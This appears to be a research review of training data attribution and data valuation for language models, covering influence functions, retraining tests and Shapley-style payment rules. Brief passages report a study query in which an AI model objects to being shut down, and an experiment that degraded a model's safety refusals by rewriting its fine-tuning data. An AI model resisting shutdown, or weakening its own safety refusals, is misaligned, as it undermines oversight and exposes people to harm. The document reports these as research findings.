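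In its ideal form, TracIn accounts for the entire fall in the query's loss, so Ana's and Ben's notes would share the credit for what the model learned from them, instead of each getting zero as under leave-one-out. But the ideal form requires training on one example at a time with the simplest optimiser, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that using only a few checkpoints may also make the estimates less accurate. The larger limitation is that TracIn measures an example's effect when the model trains on it and ignores whether later training reinforced or erased that effect.

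Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) simplifies the Hessian by treating the layers of a network as independent and, within each layer, treating the inputs as independent of the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces them with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients, which are easy to invert. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the directions given by these matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data.

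In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Plain gradient similarity matched the PBRF less well. They also compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass through the training data, which avoided recomputing the training gradients for each query.

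They still had to limit the computation. They scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different words. They also searched only part of the training text, at least 10 million passages in most experiments. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, in a small language model, leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and reduced the time to score examples by about a quarter.

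Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that one passage typically contributes little to an answer. On their scale, an influence of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would make the whole answer about 10% more likely. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none of the passages they plotted for eight queries reached 1. Influence was also spread very unevenly across passages. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

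The most influential passages changed with the size of the model. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which a computer called Hal is reluctant to part from its crew.

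If each gradient can be reduced from billions of numbers to a few thousand, a company can compute and store the training gradients once, then reuse them for every later query. But the compression matrix can itself be enormous. For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 numbers per gradient, it would take up 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, avoid this with LoGRA, which compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before combining them. The matrices then take up about one gigabyte.

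Choe and colleagues applied LoGRA to Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. Once the gradients were stored, LoGRA scored pairs of queries and training passages about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. It was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in tests on small models. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would need more than 50,000 terabytes, so the main limit becomes storage instead of computing.

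TrackStar, described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also stores compressed gradients and estimates the curvature from them in a single pass. The paper applied it to models of up to 8 billion parameters and a training set of 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing the search to passages that shared words with the query. Grosse and colleagues used such a filter in some experiments and warned that it could exclude influential passages related to the query in meaning but not in wording.

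Compression discards any information outside the directions it keeps, and researchers often add a later step that discards more. Raw scores tend to favour odd passages with very large gradients, so Choe and colleagues divide each score by a measure of the passage's influence on itself, and Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length. This improves search results, but the adjusted scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change. They can rank contributions, but a company that paid in proportion to them would ignore much of the difference in size between the contributions' effects.

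The Hessian is an average of one matrix per example, and inverting that average takes a lot of computation. DataInf instead inverts each example's matrix, which a simple formula makes easy, and then averages the inverses. This gives a different answer. If two examples have curvatures of 1 and 3, for instance, the inverse of the average is 0.5, but the average of the inverses is 0.67. Choe and colleagues note that DataInf applies only to fine-tuning, whereas LoGRA also works for pretraining.

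The newest shortcut, *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), compares two texts without computing gradients. It needs only a forward pass, the calculation a model performs whenever it reads a text. For each pair of tokens from the two texts, it multiplies the similarity of the model's internal representations by the similarity of its prediction errors, then adds up the products. This is equivalent to comparing gradients in the last layer alone. To justify this, Deng and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough for its final representations to be treated as free variables. That is a strong assumption, since Grosse and colleagues found influence spread roughly evenly across the layers.

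The results are still good. Deng and colleagues used several methods to choose 5% of a set of school mathematics problems and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection. Accuracy was 48.3% with the For-Value selection, 42.0% with the DataInf selection and 47.8% with all the problems. Scoring took 0.3 hours with For-Value and 1.9 with DataInf. In other tests, a method succeeded if it gave high scores to training examples of the same type as the query. A method that measures similarity well can pass such tests, but it may not accurately estimate the effect of removing an example.

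Teams can now use existing libraries for most of these calculations. Kronfluence provides K-FAC and EK-FAC, LogIX provides LoGRA, and Bergson stores full or compressed gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson to compare gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They left out EK-FAC's extra correction because in their experience it brought no clear improvement. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer library that can collect gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code. In benchmarks, the library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative and handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, but each run scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens. Model size is becoming less of an obstacle, but scoring a whole pretraining dataset still requires computing a gradient for every passage.

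## How well influence estimates predict retraining

An influence score predicts what would happen if a developer changed the training data and trained the model again, so retraining can test it. Testing the removal of one example at a time is slow because one example's effect is usually small compared with the variation between runs. Most researchers therefore remove many examples at once and check whether the scores predict which removals change the model most.

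### The linear datamodeling score

The standard version of this check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers calculate it for one query in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding the influence scores of the removed examples to the loss of the model trained on everything.
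4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses.

They then average the result over many queries. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions were no better than chance. Only the order counts, so a method can score 1 while predicting changes ten times too large.

The LDS also depends on how much data the researchers remove. Ana's, Ben's and Chen's notes have exact leave-one-out values of 0, 0 and 4 points. If the company removes one person's notes at a time, these values predict gains of 14, 14 and 10 points respectively. The real gains are the same, so the LDS is 1. If it removes two people's notes at a time, the values predict a gain of 14 points without Ana's and Ben's notes and 10 points for each of the other two pairs. The real gains are 8, 10 and 10. The LDS is −1 because the removal predicted to do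 no harm does the most. The prediction fails because Ana's and Ben's notes can replace each other, which adding up their individual values ignores.

Randomness in training lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues give the size of this effect as

measured LDS ≈ noise-free LDS / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the variance between reruns divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For their image classifier, λ was 3.43. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with the customary five, and 0.92 with 20. Strictly, the formula applies to ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, but the two differed by at most about 0.02 in their tests. LDS figures from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same number of runs.

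Noise explains much less of the shortfall for language models. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on random halves of a small set of Wikipedia text, and λ was only 0.39. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would have scored about 0.96. EK-FAC scored 0.464, even with its influence estimates averaged over ten models.

The test also takes a lot of computation. The image experiments involved 300 subsets with 40 runs each, or 12,000 trained models. Vary and colleagues reduce the number of runs by training twice on each subset, estimating the noise from the difference between the two runs, and correcting the correlation for it. This reproduced the five-run score with two to five times fewer runs. They also correct a bias that arises when there are few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result as 96 without it. The test still requires dozens of complete training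 runs, so it can't be used for the pretraining of a leading model.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to avoid the noise and most of the approximations in earlier methods. MAGIC fixes the randomness of training, so the loss on a query depends only on the weight of each training example. It then works backward through the training run to calculate the derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight.

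For plain gradient descent, let qₜ be the gradient of the final query loss with respect to the parameters at step t. At the end of training this is the ordinary query gradient g_q. For each earlier step,

qₜ = (I − ηHₜ) qₜ₊₁

where η is the learning rate and Hₜ is the Hessian for the batch at that step. Whenever an example z appears in a batch, MAGIC adds

η g_z · qₜ₊₁

to its score. Unrolled differentiation, which runs forward, follows one example's effect on all the parameters. Running backward instead follows the effect of all the parameters on one query, so a single pass scores every training example. The same calculation works for more complicated optimisers, as long as it also tracks whatever they store between steps.

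MAGIC computes the exact effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but it still has to extrapolate from that to removing the example entirely. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, suppose the mean has settled at 8, the learning rate is 0.1 and the query is the number 6. Counted backward from the last training step, the contributions of 20 are −1.92, −1.54, −1.23 and so on, which add up to −9.6. This matches the influence function's estimate, but removing 20 actually changes the loss by −3. The straight-line estimate is this far off because one number in five is a large share of the data to remove.

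MAGIC is very accurate when smaller amounts of data are removed. Ilyas and Engstrom trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and removed a random 1% of the data each time. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on instructions and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this task, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the two methods it was compared with were wrong by at least a factor of ten. Those methods were EK-FAC and TRAK, which compares randomly compressed gradients, usually from several models.

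Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. All the retrained models shared the same random choices, so removing data had some effects specific to those choices. A method that perfectly predicted the average effect over runs with different random choices would miss these effects and score below 1.

MAGIC has three practical limits:

- Its accuracy declines as more data is removed, and the drop was visible when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%.
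- It needs training in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects. A simple way to get this is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps gets no credit.
- Each query costs three to five times as much as training the model. For one query on CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC and TRAK took far longer, but their cost hardly rises with the number of queries. Exact scores for 500 queries would cost as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

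*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes needed. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can measure each example's influence on any weighted mixture of queries. A company that only wants to know how each example affects the average loss on its validation set can therefore treat that average as one query and run one pass. It needs many passes only if it wants separate scores for separate queries.

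Chen and colleagues developed SPELL, which runs a limited number of passes on mixtures that should give a high linear datamodeling score (LDS). After each one, it runs a forward pass to measure how much every query has in common with the mixture. It then estimates each query's scores from these measurements. They tested SPELL with 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories.

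| Backward passes for 500 queries | Photographs, 1% removed | Photographs, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.393 | 0.395 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

SPELL did better than any other practical choice of mixtures, but its LDS was only 35% to 40% of MAGIC's when it used a tenth as many passes, and about half when it used a fifth as many. In the bottom row, MAGIC also did worse on the photographs when more data was removed, but not on the stories. Training started from scratch for the photographs and from a pretrained model for the stories.

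Chen and colleagues' other method, MAGE, minimises the total error in the scores instead. With 100 passes on the photographs, it reduced this error to 16% of the size of the scores, but its LDS was only 0.343. Queries with large scores dominate the total, so a method can predict those well and still mispredict most of the others.

Other methods that trace a training run contain a more basic error. They usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed one example from one batch, finished the run with everything else unchanged, and compared the result with the estimates. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.480 to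 0.842 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest.

Even after this correction, the correlation depended heavily on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, it was 0.665 at the lowest rate and 0.276 at the highest. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate. The errors build up over the rest of the run, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early. A ranking that mixes early and late documents is therefore less trustworthy than one within a single batch.

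### Finding the examples that taught a property

A high LDS doesn't establish whether the top-ranked examples are the ones from which the model learned what the query tests. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues needed training examples whose role they already knew. They removed from a corpus every sentence they could find with a particular property, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. The removed sentences made the difference on these queries, so a good method should rank them near the top.

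Four of the properties were grammatical. One was the choice of quantifier after "there", since "There are few cars" is grammatical and "There are all cars" is not. The others were reflexive pronouns such as "himself", word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The remaining properties were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. GPT-2-type models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model learned facts from 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

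Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. In the largest model, accuracy on the "anymore" sentences fell from 86% to 54%, and on reflexives from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On the "there" sentences it fell only from 98% to 91%, probably because the filter missed some examples. Facts were harder to remove. Among facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points in the general corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. That left 52 facts from the general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia for the test.

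Sindlinger and colleagues then used gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC to score about 5 million training sentences for each property. They ranked the sentences by how much more each one supported the correct version of a query than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the filtered set. As a baseline they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

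| Property (largest models) | Best influence method, share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% | worse |
| Word order in questions | at most 51% | about the same |
| Words such as "anymore" | at most 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Each model came from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

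Keyword search scored perfectly on reflexives because the two versions of a query differ only in a word such as "himself", and any sentence containing that word is likely to belong to the filtered set. The same procedure puts it at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search returns any sentence that mentions France. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, and in the paper that introduced TrackStar, keyword search was better at retrieving passages that state a fact. But keyword search doesn't use the model, so it would return the same sentences even if the model had learned nothing from them.

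Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Others looked more like by-products of the method. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

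In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such indirect examples matter by removing them. They trained small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained from scratch. This lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The extra drop in accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

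Deleting the 60,000 sentences that keyword search ranked highest lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific, with accuracy falling by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon the deleted sentences were chosen for and by 0.3 points on the others. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, deleting 60,000 of those also lowered accuracy less, though many more direct examples remained in the corpus and could take their place.

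So a sentence that Sindlinger and colleagues would count as a miss can belong to a group that the model depends on. Dai and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that influence scores can be used to identify such a group. They deleted 2.5% of the corpus at once, so the experiment doesn't test the score of any single sentence.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Deleting influential examples was much less effective in a study of fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to find the examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour. In separate runs, they deleted the selected examples (2.5% of the data), doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers while keeping the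 questions.

The influence formula predicts the effects of deleting examples or giving them extra weight, but neither change had a reliable effect. Some changes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked in both directions. The model declined to respond more often when the new answers were refusals and less often when they were confident. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

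The results were similar when Luo and colleagues tried to change how often a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples predicted to encourage refusal most gave 0.825, and so did deleting those predicted to discourage it most. Rewriting the encouraging examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631.

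Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find the right examples but that reweighting fails to exploit them. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for behaviours with an obvious opposite. But rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it, so a large effect from rewriting is weak evidence of how much the original contributed. If a contributor's answers could be deleted without consequence, their leave-one-out value is small, however useful it would be to rewrite them.

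Deletion affected Dai and colleagues' models much more than Luo and colleagues', although both teams removed about the same share of the data. It is not clear why. One plausible reason is that Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may already have learned when to decline, while Dai and colleagues' models had no other source for the grammar.

### Agreement between methods

Checking whether different methods agree takes less compute than retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings, and word overlap (including BM25). Embeddings are lists of numbers from a separate model that places similar texts close together. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks,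 including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and applied the methods to 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

Agreement between methods was measured in three ways: how similarly two methods represent the documents, how well their full rankings correlate, and how often one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher. Methods in the same family represented documents similarly, although their full rankings often agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low on all three measures, and this hardly changed from one model to another. In the pairwise test, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-overlap method was paired with an embedding method.

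This supports Grosse and colleagues' warning about word-overlap filters. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family when using a low-compute method to narrow the search before applying a more compute-intensive one.

Gradient methods with and without a curvature correction predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth's pairwise test learns the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as perfect predictors of each other. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the rankings match for some queries and are reversed for others. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this kind of result as agreement about the relative importance of documents, but reversed rankings would be a serious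 disagreement about which documents help and which do harm.

Schoenegger and Roth did not compare any of the methods with retraining on changed data, so we can't tell from the methods' agreement which one is right. If two methods produce very different rankings, at most one of them can predict retraining well, and perhaps neither does.

### Failure or a different question

The poor results could mean either that influence estimates are inaccurate or that they are reasonable estimates of something other than the effect of retraining.

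There is good evidence for the second reading. Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions closely match the PBRF, a small adjustment to the finished model, even when they fail to match retraining from scratch. Dai and colleagues accept this and describe their scores as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on a sentence. The strongest evidence comes from MAGIC, whose predictions are almost perfect when the estimate and the test concern the same training run and little data is removed. A first-order estimate can therefore work in a neural network.

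The gap between influence estimates and retraining results cannot be explained entirely by the two answering different questions. Correcting for AdamW nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2 while the quantity being predicted stayed the same, so the earlier shortfall was error in the estimates. Luo and colleagues made the kind of change that influence functions describe, and the predicted effects did not appear. Their changes were much larger than the infinitesimal ones in the formula, but MAGIC still predicted well when 5% of the data was removed in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning test, so size alone is an unconvincing explanation.

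The first reading fits the practical methods better. Influence is a sound measure of how small changes affect a particular training run, but EK-FAC and related methods estimate it only roughly, and using those estimates to predict the average effect over new runs requires a further approximation. The scores can still help find groups of relevant data, as the grammar experiments show, but their numerical values are much weaker evidence of how much a single document contributed.

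## The Shapley value: averaging over all possible datasets

Even an exact leave-one-out calculation gives Ana and Ben nothing, because it measures what each one's notes add to a dataset that already contains the other's identical notes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, also measures what notes add to smaller datasets. If the students handed in their notes one at a time, the company could retrain the model after each arrival and credit that student with the rise in accuracy. A student's Shapley value is their average credit over every order in which the three could arrive.

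| Order of arrival | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ana, Chen, Ben | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben, Ana, Chen | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ben, Chen, Ana | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Chen, Ana, Ben | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Chen, Ben, Ana | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.33 |

The averages add up to the whole gain of 14, whereas leave-one-out values, which treat every student as the last to arrive, add up to only 4. Chen has the highest Shapley value even though Chen's notes are the least useful alone, because some of what the model learns from them is in nobody else's notes.

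The same numbers come from averaging by dataset size. Ana's notes add 10 points to an empty dataset. They add 0 to Ben's notes and 6 to Chen's, an average of 3, and they add 0 to both together. The average of 10, 3 and 0 is 4.33. For n contributions, the formula is

φ(z) = (1/n) × the sum over all S of [U(S with z) − U(S)] / N(S)

where S runs over every dataset that the company could assemble from the other contributions, including the empty one, and N(S) is the number of those datasets that are the same size as S.

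A value can also be negative. Among the British health centres that Ghorbani and Zou valued, the one in Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Across the whole population, age was the strongest predictor of the disease, but the Nottingham records showed no significant age difference between patients with and without a diagnosis. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this mismatch misled the model.

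### The argument for the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to work out what it is worth to a player to take part in a game. He proved that a few simple conditions leave only one possible rule. Applied to data, they are:

1. Efficiency: the values of all the contributions add up to the gain from the full dataset.
2. Symmetry: two contributions that make the same difference to every dataset have the same value.
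3. Null player: a contribution that makes no difference to any dataset has a value of zero.
4. Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a contribution's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Efficiency requires the company's payments for data to add up to exactly what it gained from the data. Symmetry requires equal payment for two pieces of data that would improve the model equally whatever other data they were added to, and the null-player condition requires that data that never changes the model's performance earns nothing. Linearity means that if a company scores a model by adding its results on two tests, the value of each piece of data for the combined score is the sum of its values for the two tests.

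The students' notes show why these conditions are enough to determine every value. The notes contain three blocks of material: one worth 6 points that Ana and Ben share but Chen lacks, one worth 4 that only Chen has, and one worth 4 that all three have. Suppose the company scores each block separately. On the first block, Ana and Ben are interchangeable and Chen adds nothing, so the first three conditions give Ana and Ben 3 points each. By the same reasoning, Chen gets all 4 points of the second block, and each student gets 1.33 points of the third. The company can then add these points by linearity, which gives Ana and Ben 4.33 each and Chen 5.33. Any table of utilities breaks down into blocks like these, though some may have negative worth, so the conditions always determine every value.

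Ghorbani and Zou applied the theorem to machine learning by treating each data source as a player and the model's performance as the reward. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) proposed the same approach that year as a way to share profits and to set compensation after data breaches.

But Ghorbani and Zou list only symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity, and conclude that these determine the value up to a constant multiple. These three conditions aren't enough, because leave-one-out values also satisfy them. The slip is easy to make because Shapley's theorem is often stated with three axioms, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, but the first of those combines efficiency with the null-player condition. Dropping efficiency leaves infinitely many possible rules, called semivalues. The case for the Shapley value over other semivalues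 therefore depends on whether the values need to add up to the total.

### Whether the values should add up

Requiring the values to add up to the total makes sense if the aim is to divide something. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, starts with a model that earns a specific profit and treats data valuation as the problem of splitting that profit between the data sources.

Efficiency matters much less if the aim is to find bad data. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, point out that doubling every value changes the total but not the ranking, which is all a company needs to look for mislabeled examples. They call efficiency "not essential" in machine learning. Even for payments, a company can scale any set of positive values to fit its budget. But scaling breaks linearity, because values scaled separately for two exams generally don't add up to the values scaled for the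 combined mark.

Dropping efficiency allows a company to choose a rule that copes better with noise. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value, which is the plain average of a contribution's marginal contributions to all possible datasets of the others:

Banzhaf(z) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum over all S of [U(S with z) − U(S)]

Ana's four marginal contributions are 10, 0, 6 and 0, so her value is 4. Ben's value is also 4. Chen's marginal contributions are 8, 4, 4 and 4, so Chen's value is 5. The three values add up to 13.

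The advantage comes from how the two rules weight individual datasets. With 20 contributions, any one of them could be added to 524,288 different datasets made from the others. The Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on two of these, the empty dataset and the one containing all the other contributions, so a lucky or unlucky training run on either can distort the result. The Banzhaf value weights all the datasets equally, so most of the randomness averages out.

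Wang and Jia measure this protection with a "safety margin". Suppose one example beats another by at least τ, on average, at every dataset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the order of the two examples. For 20 examples, their formulas give a margin of τ for leave-one-out values, about 13τ for Shapley values and 512τ for Banzhaf values.

Wang and Jia also valued photographs from CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seeds used in training. For 20 of the photographs, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The first two rankings were almost entirely noise. But a stable ranking can still be poor. In their search for mislabeled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best on six, the Shapley value or a reweighted version of it on another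 six, and leave-one-out on one.

### Datasets nobody would train on

Of Ana's 4.33 points, 3.33 come from adding her notes to an empty dataset, yet no company would build a product from one student's notes. Small datasets matter even more as the number of contributors grows. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies utilities that change smoothly as the mix of data changes. One person's effect on a dataset's utility is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of others in it, but the Shapley value gives every dataset size the same weight. By the paper's approximation, if there are 1,000 contributors, datasets containing at most 100 of the others account for about 69% of a typical value, and those containing at most 10 account for 39%.

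The analyst's choices are also most arbitrary for small datasets. In Diehl and Wilson's credit example, people's payouts depended heavily on how the analyst scored datasets that were too small for the model to work properly.

There is a good case for counting small datasets if the aim is to divide the whole gain. A model usually improves most when it has little data, so any rule that divides the total has to credit somebody for that early improvement. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every utility function must be identical. A company therefore cannot keep all four conditions and also ignore small datasets.

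Kwon and Zou's other defence concerns bad data, and they argue that small datasets should count even more. Adding one example to a large dataset changes the model so little that noise hides the effect. In experiments with 200 examples, they flipped the labels of a tenth and compared marginal contributions at each dataset size. In small datasets, the contributions of mislabeled examples were clearly different from those of correct ones, but above a size of 150 the two overlapped on all the classification tasks.

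Their alternative, Beta Shapley, allows the analyst to choose how much weight each size gets. One way to see how it relates to the other rules is to imagine including each of the other contributions with probability t, then measuring what z adds:

- If t is always 1, the average is the leave-one-out value.
- If t is always ½, it is the Banzhaf value.
- If t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it is the Shapley value.
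- Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that two parameters, α and β, control. A larger α favours small datasets and a larger β favours large ones.

With α = 4, β = 1 and three students, 67% of the weight goes to the empty dataset, 27% to datasets with one other student's notes, and 7% to the dataset with both. Ana and Ben get 7.47 each and Chen gets 6.67, so Chen drops from first place to last. Under these weights, a student's value depends mostly on how useful their notes are alone, and little on whether anyone else has the same material.

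This seems reasonable for detecting wrong labels in a few hundred records, the kind of task Kwon and Zou tested. It is harder to justify for a language model. A model trained from scratch on a handful of documents can't answer any questions, so its score gives almost no information about which documents are good.

Whatever the weights, the average does not show which contributions overlap. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three clients and three types of data, each type worth a third of the total score. In the first case, each client has a different type. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have the same two types and client 3 has the remaining one. Every client's Shapley value is one third in both cases, but clients 1 and 3 together achieve two thirds of the score in the first case and all of it in the second. This difference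 matters to a buyer who can afford data from only two clients.

### Orders that never happened

If Ana handed in her notes in March and Ben in April, it may seem strange to credit Ben for orders in which he comes first. Ana would get 10 points, Ben 0 and Chen 4 if we counted only the actual order of arrival.

Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an evaluation of a player's prospects, made before anyone knows how events will turn out. On this view, the orders are a way of averaging over possible circumstances and need not have happened. In practice, arrival dates also have no effect on the finished model, because the company shuffles all the notes together before training. Paying by date would give Chen 8 points for arriving first and 4 for arriving last, even though the notes and the product would be the same.

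The best reply is that the argument doesn't need orders, because dividing the material into blocks and splitting each block equally among the people who supplied it gave the same values. Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, generalises this idea by representing any game as a set of costly facilities assigned to the players. This gives an obvious fair way to share the costs, and he shows that the fair shares are the Shapley values.

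The real order does matter if one contribution was made from another. If Ben copied Ana's notes, an equal split is hard to defend, but symmetry requires it because the two sets have the same effect on the model. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric version of the Shapley value for such data. One simple asymmetric rule averages only over the orders in which Ana comes before Ben. Ana then gets 8.67, Ben gets 0 and Chen still gets 5.33. To use this rule, the company needs to know who copied whom, and it can't work that out from the utilities.

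### Linearity and the least core

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, object to linearity instead. Researchers usually justify linearity by saying that values for individual test questions should add up to the value for the whole test. Yan and Procaccia reply that a company can define a single score for the whole test, so it has no separate values to add up.

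Linearity is still convenient. For example, *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to value training examples for one test case at a time. But convenience is a weak reason to call a rule fair. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) offers a stronger defence by showing that another condition, strong positivity, can replace linearity. Roughly, strong positivity means that a contribution can't lose value when none of its marginal contributions falls, which is hard to object to. The paper also shows that the conditions need to hold only for games built from the one in question and its smaller versions, so a company can use the theorem without taking a view on unrelated games.

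Yan and Procaccia prefer a rule based on stability. They imagine that any group of contributors could leave and earn the utility of its own data elsewhere. A set of payments that gives every group at least that much is in the core. Often no such payments exist, so they use the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible:

minimise e, such that the payments add up to U(D) and every group S receives at least U(S) − e

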